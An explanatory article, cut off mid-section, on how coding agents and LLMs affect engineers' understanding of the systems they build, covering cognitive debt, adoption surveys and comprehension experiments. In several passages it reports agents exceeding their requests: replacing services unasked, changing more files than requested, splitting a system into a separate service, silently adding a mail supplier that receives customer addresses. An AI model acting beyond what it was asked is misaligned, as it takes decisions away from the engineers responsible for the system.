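# How reliance on AI tools for engineering design affects engineers' understanding of their systems

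## What does it mean for an engineer to understand a system?

Engineering design is deciding what form a bridge, a machine or a computer program will take. Engineers used to make nearly all of those decisions themselves, with help from handbooks, calculators and drawing software. Since the early 2020s, many have handed part of the work to large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and code and generate more of it on request. An LLM can propose how to split a program into parts, choose the components and write the code. The engineer is still responsible for the result, and needs some understanding of the system to judge whether it is sound, repair it when it breaks and change it when requirements change. Most research on whether engineers still have that understanding when an LLM made the decisions has been on software, so most of its vocabulary comes from programming.

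### Decisions and the reasons for them

Engineers building a small web shop that sells lamps, for example, have to choose a database, the program that stores the shop's products, customers and orders. A relational database keeps this information in linked tables and enforces strict rules, such as that every order must belong to an existing customer. A document database stores each product as a looser record, so a solar lamp and a desk lamp can have different fields, but it usually leaves more of the checking to the shop's own code. Suppose the engineers choose the relational database because faulty orders cost money and their lamps are all similar.

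That is a design decision, a choice among alternatives that shapes the system's structure or behaviour. It is also part of the shop's architecture, which consists of the system's main parts, how they connect, and the choices that are hard to reverse. After two years, nearly every part of the shop will read from and write to that database, and replacing it could take months. The colour of the checkout button is also a design decision, but anyone can change it in a minute.

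The design rationale is the set of reasons behind a decision, including the alternatives the engineers rejected. It is hard to find in code. A newcomer who reads the shop's code can see that it uses a relational database, but not that the team considered a document database or why they rejected it. Some teams therefore keep architecture decision records (ADRs), short documents that each state one decision, its context and its consequences. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) advises engineers to write down their reasons when they make a decision, since recovering them later can be difficult and sometimes impossible.

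### Naur's theory of programming

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that good records cannot fully solve the problem. In his view, the main product of programming is a theory that the programmers hold in their heads, and the program text and its documents are by-products.

Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who understands Newton's mechanics in this sense, for example, knows more than the equation that force equals mass times acceleration. They can see that it applies to both a pendulum and a planet, and they can recognise new cases. Naur held that no list of rules can capture this ability to see which situations are alike, just as rules cannot capture how we recognise a face.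 A programmer's theory of how the program relates to the part of the world it serves depends on the same ability, so no document could fully capture it.

The main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A team that Naur calls group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted one for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. By contract they received the annotated program text, full documentation, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B then sent group A proposals for adding the new features, for review.

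Several of group B's major proposals made no use of the facilities for extension that the compiler's structure already offered and the documentation discussed at length. Instead, group B proposed patches that would have worked but destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and could suggest simple solutions that fit the existing structure. With that help, group B got the compiler they wanted. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it useless.

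Naur's second case is a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring factory production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

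Both cases are recollections, some of them second-hand, rather than experiments, and a sceptic could say that group B just needed another month with the manuals. Still, they make it hard to believe that handing over code and documents is the same as handing over understanding. Naur went further and called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation alone. In his view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs, and a new team would usually do better to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh. That is surely too strong. The blogger codepoetics replies in *Holding A Theory* that readers can recover part of the theory from traces in the program itself, and that LLMs are remarkably good at following these traces even though they lack a theory of their own. The same writer compares the trouble LLMs cause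 in a codebase to group B's patches.

### Four tests

"Understanding" is a vague word, but the compiler and factory cases suggest abilities to look for in an engineer. Naur says that people who hold the theory of a program can explain why each part is what it is and respond constructively to requests for modifications. The factory programmers show a third ability, finding faults. Prediction is not on Naur's list, but it follows from knowing how the program maps onto the world. Storey treats wrong predictions as a reliable warning sign, as when a team member makes a change and gets a result they didn't expect.

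In the lamp shop, the four tests might go like this. Can the engineer predict what two customers will each see if they click "buy" on the last lamp in the same second? Can the engineer explain why every order stores its own copy of the price when the product table already holds one? (Prices change, and an old invoice must show what the customer paid.) If a customer reports a double charge, does the engineer know where to look first? If the owner wants to sell gift cards, can the engineer add them without breaking refunds?

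A person can pass some of these tests and fail others. The shop's owner, who has never read the code, may predict the checkout's behaviour perfectly from long use. The last test is harder to score than it looks. As Naur pointed out, there are usually many ways to make a given modification that all produce the right behaviour, but some fit the design while others are patches stuck onto it. Group B's proposals were patches. You can't distinguish the two by checking whether the gift cards work today, and the difference may only show several changes later.

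### Cognitive debt

Technical debt is a metaphor from Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing because the team gains speed now, but the rough code slows down every later change. Cognitive debt applies the metaphor to what people know. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other informal sources, defines it as the gap that builds up between how well a person or team understands the software and how well they need to understand it for their present or future work on it.

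The word "requires" is important because nobody understands all of a large system. Long before LLMs, programmers used libraries they had not read and pasted in code they only half understood. Tavantzis and colleagues count a gap as a problem only where it gets in the way of the work. "Comprehension debt" is a common synonym, but some definitions of it are broader. Addy Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human genuinely understands. By that definition, a module that nobody understands adds to the debt even if nobody will ever need to work on it. The narrower definition excludes such modules, but applying it takes some guesswork because no team knows exactly what its future work will be.

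Storey describes cognitive debt as one of three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code. For example, the lamp shop calculates discounts in three separate places, so every new rule requires three edits. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time. The discount code may be tidy even though nobody on the team can say what happens to a discount when a customer returns half an order. Intent debt comes from missing or outdated documents. If the shop has promised to delete old addresses after two years and no one wrote that down, an engineer or an AI tool may rebuild the customer table and leave the deletion out. The three kinds of debt make each other worse. Newcomers who cannot find the reasons for a design form a poor mental model of it (their internal picture of how the system works), people with poor mental models write worse code, and bad code is harder to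 understand. Storey suspects that AI tools may reduce technical debt, since they can tidy code and write tests, while speeding up the growth of the other two.

The proposed mechanism is that people who write code themselves, even bad code, have to work out what it should do, and so they build at least part of a mental model. People who accept code from an LLM can skip that step. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using a tool to reduce the mental work a task demands, such as putting an appointment in a calendar instead of remembering it. Offloading is often sensible. Storey reserves the term "cognitive surrender" for something worse, adopting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. This is similar to the automation complacency that researchers have long studied in people who supervise machines.

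Some readers of Storey's first blog post on the subject argued that this loss of understanding was just sloppy engineering under a new name, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle, but answered that the incentives have shifted, and that new structure now takes so little effort to produce that it can change faster than even a disciplined team can absorb. Storey's own evidence for this is thin. It consists mainly of one student team that stalled because no one could explain its design decisions, and the testimony of working programmers.

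Experimenters define understanding so that they can measure it in a few hours. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) define individual cognitive debt as one person understanding a system too little to perform a specific task on it. They measure this by planting errors in code and recording how many the person finds and how fast, which is close to the fault-finding test above.

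The same gap in an engineer's knowledge can count as debt under the individual definition but not under the team definition. If the lamp shop's payments specialist knows nothing about the search page, Storey would not call this debt as long as a colleague understands the page and the others know whom to ask. Oertel and colleagues would call it debt as soon as somebody asks the specialist to repair the search. We therefore can't tell from an experiment on individuals how much understanding a team has lost. Colleagues may cover each other's gaps, but they may not if they all rely on the same tool instead of thinking for themselves.

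Losing skill is different from having cognitive debt. A first-rate engineer who joined the lamp shop this morning has a great deal of cognitive debt but has lost no skill. A veteran might know every part of the shop's system but, after three years of asking an LLM, no longer be able to design a database for a different business. The newcomer might catch up by reading about the system or spending an hour with a colleague, while the veteran would need practice to regain the skill. The literature does not always distinguish the two problems. Oertel and colleagues trace one use of "cognitive debt" to a study that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, and another to a survey of science and engineering students. In both, the phrase refers to a decline in people's own mental engagement and abilities. Here it refers only to a lack of understanding of a particular system.

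### The tools and their users

The first mainstream AI coding assistants appeared in 2021, according to Our World in Data. The early ones completed the line or block of code that a programmer had begun. Chat assistants, which came next, are LLM tools that answer questions and propose work for the engineer to apply. A coding agent plans changes, edits files and runs programs itself. It often delivers the result as a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that someone reviews before it is added. A programmer using line completion was present for every line, but one working with an agent may not see the code until it is finished. *Who Finishes the Job? (2026)* repeats a summary of this shift as one from software that humans wrote with help from agents to software that agents write and humans review.

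In the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Use of agents grew later. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

The highest current figure comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such agents, but it weighted its sample to resemble the world's developers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published in October, reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. They mostly use AI to generate code in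 areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%), and much less to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems (20%). Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part. Our World in Data warns in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that they may not represent developers worldwide and that the question about AI use changed in 2026.

Public code shows less use of coding agents than the surveys do. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites an estimate that 22 to 29% of more than 120,000 software projects showed signs of coding agents in February 2026. In a newer sample of recently started projects, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found more than twice the adoption of their earlier study, and strong signs that their method still missed some (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026). *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes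 to AI 6.7% of the changes saved in March 2026 in the projects it tracked, up from 1.6% three months before. These numbers can be consistent with the surveys, because a developer who uses an agent once a week counts as a user but may still write most of the code by hand, and agents do not always leave detectable signs.

Nearly all of these users say they trust the tools at least a little, but with conditions. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions. An engineer needs a fair amount of understanding both to notice that an agent has chosen a database and to verify the choice.

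## Which design decisions do AI tools now make, and who notices?

Suppose the owner of the lamp shop wants to let customers save lamps to a wish list and email them when the price drops. An engineer types this request into a coding agent. The agent can't write the code without settling several questions the request leaves open.

The agent assumes that only customers with an account can keep a wish list, so it stores the lists in a new table that points to the customer table. Until now the shop has stored only the current price of each lamp. To detect price drops, the agent adds a table of past prices and a program that compares them with the current prices every night. It picks an outside mail company to send the emails about price drops, which means the shop will now pass its customers' addresses to another business. The agent also makes the program try again if the mail company is down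 that night, so some customers may get the same email twice.

The agent runs the tests, which pass, and opens a pull request that changes eleven files. The engineer asked for one feature and got a nightly program, a price history and a new supplier. Each choice is defensible, but some will be hard to reverse. In a year, for example, the shop's sales reports may depend on the price history.

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* that agents silently fill in whatever a request leaves out, and that developers often don't realise they have left a decision to the agent. A human programmer would have had to make the same decisions and might not have mentioned them either, but at least one person on the team would then have known what was decided.

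### Five ways a tool shapes the architecture

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI coding tools make architectural decisions. It surveys six tools and identifies five mechanisms.

One such decision is the choice of model. Most coding tools let the user pick an LLM from a menu, and different LLMs structure code differently, so the choice affects the architecture, though users may not think of it that way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, of whom only 27% usually kept the tool's default model. Most chose deliberately, but they based the choice on the difficulty of the task (73%) or the model's particular capabilities (59%). Only 9% said that cost and usage limits had no effect on their use.

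An agent often splits a large job among several copies of itself, and the program tends to end up divided the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give individual files to separate sub-agents. If one sub-agent builds the shop's wish list page and another builds its emails, each may write its own code for calculating a discounted price, and the shop then has two versions to keep consistent.

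Developers can write rules for an agent in a file that it reads before starting, but where they give no instructions, the agent defaults to whatever was common in its training data. This mechanism has the best independent support. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes one study in which LLMs showed systematic preferences for certain programming languages and libraries (collections of ready-made code), and another in which they favoured particular cloud providers. In the second study, some LLMs replaced services in existing code without being asked.

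Scaffolding means generating the skeleton of a new project. Many tools do this from a template, and whoever wrote the template has already chosen the framework (the ready-made structure the program is built on), the database, the login system and the hosting. Konrad and colleagues note that the popular app builders Bolt.new, Lovable and v0 all start from the same three technologies for building web pages. Sharing these technologies makes it easier for a programmer to move between projects, but one security flaw could affect many of them.

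The last mechanism is the integration protocol, the standard a program uses to connect to outside services. Tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting LLMs to other software, produce systems that also use it. Some older tools write the connections directly into the code, which ties the system to the platform that generated it. In both cases, the tool determines how the parts connect.

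The survey of tools shows that these mechanisms exist, but not how often each one changes a real system. Architecture also came about without anyone stating it before AI tools, since programmers have always had favourite databases and copied templates. Konrad and colleagues respond that agents' decisions differ in scale, speed and opacity. An agent may choose the framework, database, login system and hosting in a single exchange, taking seconds where a team might take days, and it leaves no record of its reasons. Human programmers often leave no record either, but colleagues can ask them for their reasons.

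### Three prompts for one chatbot

To illustrate the argument, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, each from a different prompt with no shared context. All three chatbots used the same LLM, GPT-4o-mini, and the same web framework.

| What the prompt asked for | What the agent built | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of frequently asked questions | A loader for the list and a chat handler | 141 | 2 |
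| Return each answer in a fixed data format, with a check that the format is right | A format definition, a retry handler and a fallback reply | 472 | 4 |
| Use three tools: search the help pages, look up an account, pass the customer to a human | A register of tools, a loop for calling them and a small database | 827 | 6 |

The extra parts follow from the requests. In the second version, another program will read the chatbot's answers, so they must follow a strict format. An LLM sometimes gets the format wrong, so the system has to check each answer, ask again if the check fails, and have a fallback answer to send if every attempt fails. In the third version, the LLM may need to look up an account, read the result and then search the help pages, so the system needs a loop that allows several steps (up to ten here) and somewhere to store what has happened so far.

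Konrad and colleagues conclude that wording alone changed the architecture, but their three prompts asked for chatbots with different abilities. A chatbot that can look up a user's account does more than one that recites a list of answers, so it should need more code. They also ran each prompt only once, so nobody knows how much two runs of the same prompt would have differed. They acknowledge that "the intent is illustration, not experimental proof", and suggest that later studies use less prescriptive prompts to isolate what an agent decides unprompted. A good test would ask for the same abilities in several wordings and run each wording many times.

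The example illustrates how much can follow from a short phrase. In the paper's summary of the prompts, the second doesn't mention a fallback reply and the third doesn't mention a database. Someone who asks for "access to three tools" may not realise they have also asked for a database that someone will have to back up, secure and eventually migrate.

The agent's choices are not necessarily bad. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in the number of architectural smells after Java projects adopted agents. These smells are structural warning signs, such as two parts that each depend on the other. The paper also cites less reassuring work, in which the share of tests that agents passed fell by 27 points on average when the task came with more structural rules. But even if agents designed as well as people do, an engineer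 who didn't know about the nightly program would not think to look there when customers complained about duplicate emails.

### From advice to action

A few years ago, engineers had to implement an LLM's design by hand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that period in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, using 3,217 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on the code-hosting site GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. The 291 conversations that dealt with design contained 376 separate design tasks. About 54% of these tasks were detailed design, such as how to arrange a few classes (units of code that bundle data with the operations on it), 30% were architecture, and the rest were small idioms of code.

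The developers mostly wanted to learn about design (32% of tasks) or to get code that met a stated design requirement (30%). They asked the LLM to recommend a design in 24% of tasks and to check one of their own in 14%. Questions about architecture took a median of 11 rounds of dialogue, and none ended after a single round, while questions about standard design patterns took a median of two. Wang and colleagues suggest that architecture took longer because the answer depends on details of the project, which the developer had to supply. Explaining a project over that many rounds requires at least some thought about it.

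Wang and colleagues also surveyed 65 practitioners in June 2025. The practitioners' most common complaint was that answers were too long (49%), followed by code that didn't run (43%). Both samples are narrow, since developers chose which conversations to share and only about 6% of those invited answered the survey. The conversations also come from a time when ChatGPT usually saw only what the user pasted in, so we can't infer much from them about what people delegate to agents that can read the whole codebase.

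An experiment from the same period shows people starting to hand over whole decisions. Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, gave 18 pairs of software professionals up to 90 minutes to design a bicycle parking app for a university campus, with an LLM from the GPT-3.5 generation available. Two pairs did not use it for the design, and three had it produce the entire design document. Three pairs asked it to make a design decision for them. One of these asked which server architecture to use and got a comparison of two options, with encouragement to choose for themselves. Another asked for the most widely supported framework that was easy to learn, and adopted its answer, React Native. Still, most pairs scrutinised the LLM's output and usually reworked it.

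Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An LLM identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classified each one as made by the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write, and the agent made the rest.

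However, Anthropic counts some architectural decisions as execution. One is the choice of programming language, even though changing it in a finished system usually means rewriting the system. The method may also miss unstated decisions, which matter most here. If neither the engineer nor the agent mentions that visitors need an account to keep a wish list, an LLM reading the transcript may not list that as a decision. The agent's true share of decisions would then be higher than reported.

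Wu and colleagues asked developers in August and September 2026 how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven kinds of work. Planning came last, with 34% saying they gave agents high autonomy, compared with 53% for testing. But the kind of work explained only about 2% of the variation in their answers, while differences between developers explained 28%. Two engineers on the same team may therefore have very different habits, and a colleague who sees only the finished code can't easily tell whether the engineer or the agent made the design decisions.

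### Who notices?

Design decisions are easiest to catch before the agent starts. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) often concentrated their supervision at this stage, drafting a plan with the agent to bring out assumptions and missing details. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also preferred to settle the design in advance. A human colleague would infer what was missing from the instructions, but agents make brittle decisions when instructions lack detail.

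In 11,579 recorded sessions with two AI coding tools, developers rarely specified the task up front and instead refined their requests as they went, according to an analysis by Tang and colleagues cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Refining works well for choices that produce a visible problem. If the wish list button is in the wrong place, the engineer will see it and ask for a change. Refining works less well for a choice like a nightly program, because if the program works, the engineer has no reason to ask about it.

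Engineers can miss a design decision even when it is written in a plan. Kasibatla and colleagues give the fictional example of Nikos, a programmer building a website where researchers review each other's papers. He asks an agent to plan who may see what. The plan hides the reviewers' names from the authors, but not the authors' names from the reviewers. Nikos would have wanted both hidden, but the choice is buried in a long document and the easiest thing to do is accept it, as people often do with long contracts. Kasibatla and colleagues use the example to argue for their own tool, which turns each such choice into a separate yes-or-no question.

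Some developers notice design decisions while the agent is working. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54% said they had stepped in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. These answers show that many developers pay attention to design, but the survey covers only the choices that someone noticed.

The remaining safeguard is pull request review. Of those surveyed, 53% said they try to understand the approach behind a change when they review it, but 55% found large changes difficult to review and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, cites research showing that reviewers overwhelmingly attend to surface defects and style, not to whether a change suits the system's long-term design. It would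 leave architecture to design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews. That seems sensible for decisions people know about, but someone has to notice a decision before it can be recorded.

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) argues, in a discussion of ethics, that an agent can pick a default and the reviewer will see only code. In the lamp shop's pull request, the mail company's name might appear on one of hundreds of changed lines, with nothing to indicate that customers' addresses now leave the shop. This argument is philosophical, and nobody has yet tested it with software teams.

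It is also often unclear whose job it is to notice these decisions. Borowa, Nowak and Nowak (2026), in *Hidden or Formal Architects*, asked 54 practitioners from different companies, mostly in Poland and elsewhere in Europe, who makes architectural decisions in their teams. Of the 54 teams, 38 had no formal architect. Teams often discussed decisions together, and senior developers, specialists or technical leads usually had the final say. About a quarter of the junior developers never took part, and one interviewee thought a young developer would probably be too nervous to propose a design.

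The study is small and does not deal with AI, but it suggests how agents might bypass the conversations in which a team normally raises architectural decisions. Those conversations depend on someone bringing the decision up. A junior developer who would never have dared to propose a new database can now add one, perhaps without realising it, by asking an agent for a feature, and the senior developers may not learn of it until it breaks.

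### What practitioners think people should decide

In July 2026, 22 practitioners and researchers met for 90 minutes at a software conference in Irsee, Germany, to discuss which parts of architecture should remain human. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) moderated the session and reported it in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* They recorded and transcribed the discussion, grouped the comments by theme, and asked five participants to check the findings. They call the paper an experience report, not a formal study. Of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics and 6 worked in industry, with a median of 14 years in software development. People who attend a conference on software design probably care more about design than most programmers do.

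The group broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, be accountable for them and write the rules that agents must follow. AI could help prepare for these decisions by generating options and comparing their trade-offs. One participant's team kept a short document of rules that only humans were allowed to edit.

One participant worried about what the researchers call "solution space blindness", where an architect who accepts a workable design from an LLM skips the search that would have revealed other designs. The engineer who accepts the nightly program, for example, may never find out that the shop could have sent the emails as soon as someone lowered a price. Similarly, in Jackson and colleagues' experiment, starting from the LLM's answer tied some pairs to a design early on, and only three pairs asked for alternatives. But people also get stuck on their own first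 ideas, and every pair had access to an LLM, so we can't tell whether they would have looked further without one.

Participants also raised cognitive debt, and van Heesch and colleagues suggest three ways it builds up. People may accept a plausible decision without understanding the reasons for it, especially when little seems to be at stake. They may think about it too briefly to remember it later. Or the agent may ask for confirmation so often that they approve by reflex. These are the researchers' interpretations, and they measured none of them. The second is the most worrying for conscientious engineers, because someone could review a decision properly and still be unable to explain it months later.

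Some participants refused to delegate certain tasks for fear of losing their skills, while others saw no reason to do what a tool could do for them. Some insisted on understanding every decision, while others would accept one they didn't fully understand if the possible damage was limited. The latter position is close to the view that nobody needs to know how a well-contained part works inside. The group left open whether code still needs to be easy to maintain if AI can rewrite the whole system, and whether an adequate design is good enough when a better one might exist.

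Their usual answer to such disagreements was to go by how critical a decision is, meaning how uncertain it is and how much work it would take to change. This rule is reasonable but hard to apply to a decision that nobody has noticed. The price history looks like a detail of the wish list when the pull request arrives, and it becomes hard to change only later, once the sales reports depend on it.

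The group's own practice didn't fit the principle neatly. One practitioner asked Claude whether to move part of a system into a separate service, a program that runs on its own and exchanges messages with the rest. Claude agreed, and then, the practitioner said, "the damn thing went and split the whole thing into a separate service". The practitioner did own that decision in one sense, having raised the idea and been delighted with the result. But splitting a system also means deciding which data moves to the new service, how the two parts communicate and what each does when the other is down. The report doesn't record who made those choices.

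## How well do engineers understand what they built with AI?

People can learn a design they did not choose, so the practitioner whose system Claude split in two may have understood the new service well after an hour with the code. To measure how much people learn, researchers ask them to build something with AI and something without it, then test them on what they built.

Oertel and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, a crossover experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Every participant worked under every condition, so a difference between conditions can't come from one group being better programmers.

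### Planted faults

Each participant received three short Java programming tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. Each task required a single method, a named block of code that does one job. Participants wrote one method by hand, made another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. They read all three descriptions before learning which task they would do in which way, so they had little reason to skim.

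Both finished methods had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four faults in each, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Examples of faults were a plus that should be a minus, a reversed condition, or a number off by one. The altered code still compiled and participants could not use any other tools, so they had to find the faults by reading. Oertel and colleagues had kept this exercise secret and told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who expect a test on their code may study it more than usual.

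| Code | Faults found | Modelled time per fault | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Made with the chat assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

The time per fault is the time a participant spent on a method divided by the number of faults they found. Somebody who finds three faults in two minutes scores 40 seconds, and somebody who finds none scores the whole time. The measure rewards both speed and thoroughness but can't separate them, so two faults in 80 seconds count the same as four in 160. The times in the table come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the participants' experience, and gives less weight to a few very slow searches. The plain averages were 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds.

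By this measure, people understood the code they made with the assistant much better than code they had never seen. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into the program seems to teach people a fair amount. The gap between generated and hand-written code is smaller, and only just statistically significant. Participants needed about 22% less time per fault in code they had written by hand, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%.

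Part of the advantage comes from memory. Participants said they spotted 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the generated code. Oertel and colleagues argue that both memory and comprehension matter for cognitive debt. That's fair, but participants searched for the faults in the same session in which they programmed. After three months, they may have forgotten most of a method they wrote by hand, and the advantage could be smaller.

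The assistant was also weak by the standards of late 2026. For data protection, the researchers ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, on their own hardware, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning to make it answer faster. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt all ten times. Participants therefore often had to work out what was wrong, which is a good way to learn a piece of code. A stronger LLM would have given them less to repair and so less reason to read the code. But Oertel and colleagues also suggest that a better model's code might be closer to what people expect and therefore easier to follow.

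### Ten minutes saved, thirty seconds lost

Programming a method took an average of 24 minutes and 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes and 31 seconds with the assistant, a saving of about 10 minutes. Inspecting the code later took 2 minutes and 3 seconds if it was hand-written and 2 minutes and 33 seconds if it was generated, which is 30 seconds longer. At that rate, someone would have to inspect the method about 20 times before the extra reading cancelled the saving, and few teams will reread an invoice calculator that often.

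That sum leaves out the difference in quality between the two inspections. With four faults in each method, participants missed about one more fault in every three inspections of generated code. If that fault puts the wrong amount on the lamp shop's invoices, dealing with it could easily take more than ten minutes. On the other hand, people know a method better after inspecting it once, so the 30-second penalty should shrink with each reading.

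The figure of 20 probably doesn't apply to a large system. A single method fits on a screen, and participants could see the description of what it should do. In a real system, much of the difficulty comes from how parts affect each other, like the lamp shop's sales reports and price history, and an engineer may first have to discover that they are connected. Three participants who noticed little or no difference in their understanding of these small tasks expected a bigger difference on larger ones.

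The comparison with hand-written code also makes ordinary practice look better than it is. In a team of ten, most of the code an engineer reads is somebody else's, so it is closer to the unseen code in the experiment, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A colleague who used AI to produce the code may be less able to explain it.

### Why writing something helps people remember it

People remember what they produce better than what they read, which Slamecka and Graf named the generation effect in *The Generation Effect* (1978). If you see the word "hot" and have to come up with its opposite, beginning with c, you are more likely to remember "cold" later than if you had read the two words side by side. Similarly, a programmer is probably more likely to remember the condition for a discount after coming up with it than after reading it in an AI tool's answer.

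Cognitive offloading, the use of a tool to reduce mental work, weakens memory. Oertel and colleagues cite *Consequences of Cognitive Offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), which reports three experiments with 172 participants each. Participants copied patterns on a screen and could look back at the original instead of memorising it. When the researchers made looking back harder, participants did it less and copied less well, but they remembered the patterns better in a surprise test afterwards.

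In the third experiment, some participants had to look back as much as possible but knew that a memory test was coming, and they almost completely avoided the loss. Offloading therefore does not have to harm memory, because people can spend the effort it frees on learning if they have a reason to.

The participants in the programming experiment had no such reason. The assistant saved them ten minutes, but the screen recordings show no obvious increase in checking. 27 people ran the supplied tests on generated code, and 25 ran them on code they had written themselves. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. "Tests pass, zap, done," said one, who expected to deal with the consequences later. Engineers who know they will have to maintain a program might behave more like the forewarned participants in the copying experiment, though at work the maintenance may come a year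 later and may fall to somebody else.

Oertel and colleagues also calculated how many lines of each final method came from the assistant and how much of the task description the participant had pasted into prompts. People who relied on the assistant's code took longer to find faults, as did people who pasted the description, and those who did both took even longer than the two separate effects would suggest. Someone who pastes in the problem and copies out the solution has not had to put either into their own words. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who found a task hard to begin with may have pasted more.

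### Agents and longer tasks

Coding agents leave people even less of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, with two symbols per turn. All the students had AI help. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that only helped with syntax, such as how to centre something on a page, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

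The agent users built more accurate games in less time than the chatbot users. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing the whole program. When asked which of two equivalent snippets was in their code, agent users chose correctly 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while chatbot users chose correctly 96% of the time. Agent users also did worse at stating the purpose of a snippet they were shown, with 63% correct against 86%. This second gap matters more, since an engineer rarely needs to recall which of two equivalent loops is in a file.

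Agent users did about as well at predicting what would happen if someone changed the code (74% against 75%). Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The second explanation would make them like the lamp shop's owner, who knows the checkout only from using it. But the questions showed the code snippet, so a student who knew web programming well could also have worked out the answer on the spot.

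The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games without the agent. They added a new way to win, coloured the symbols and built a reset button. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' analysis, agent users benefited from starting with a better program but lost roughly as much because they understood it less. A student who inherited a good program from a classmate would have had the same advantage.

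In 79% of their prompts, the agent users just copied the requirements. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who moved on to the next prompt without reviewing the changes. The reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, so we can't attribute the difference to reviewing alone. Even so, they scored below the chatbot users' average, which suggests that reading an agent's changes doesn't fully substitute for writing them.

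These students answered from memory. In a larger crossover experiment, *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues let participants look at their code while they answered. The 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers, did two tasks of up to 75 minutes, such as adding features to the game Snake. They could use GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or any other AI tool in one task and no AI tools in the other. The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it.

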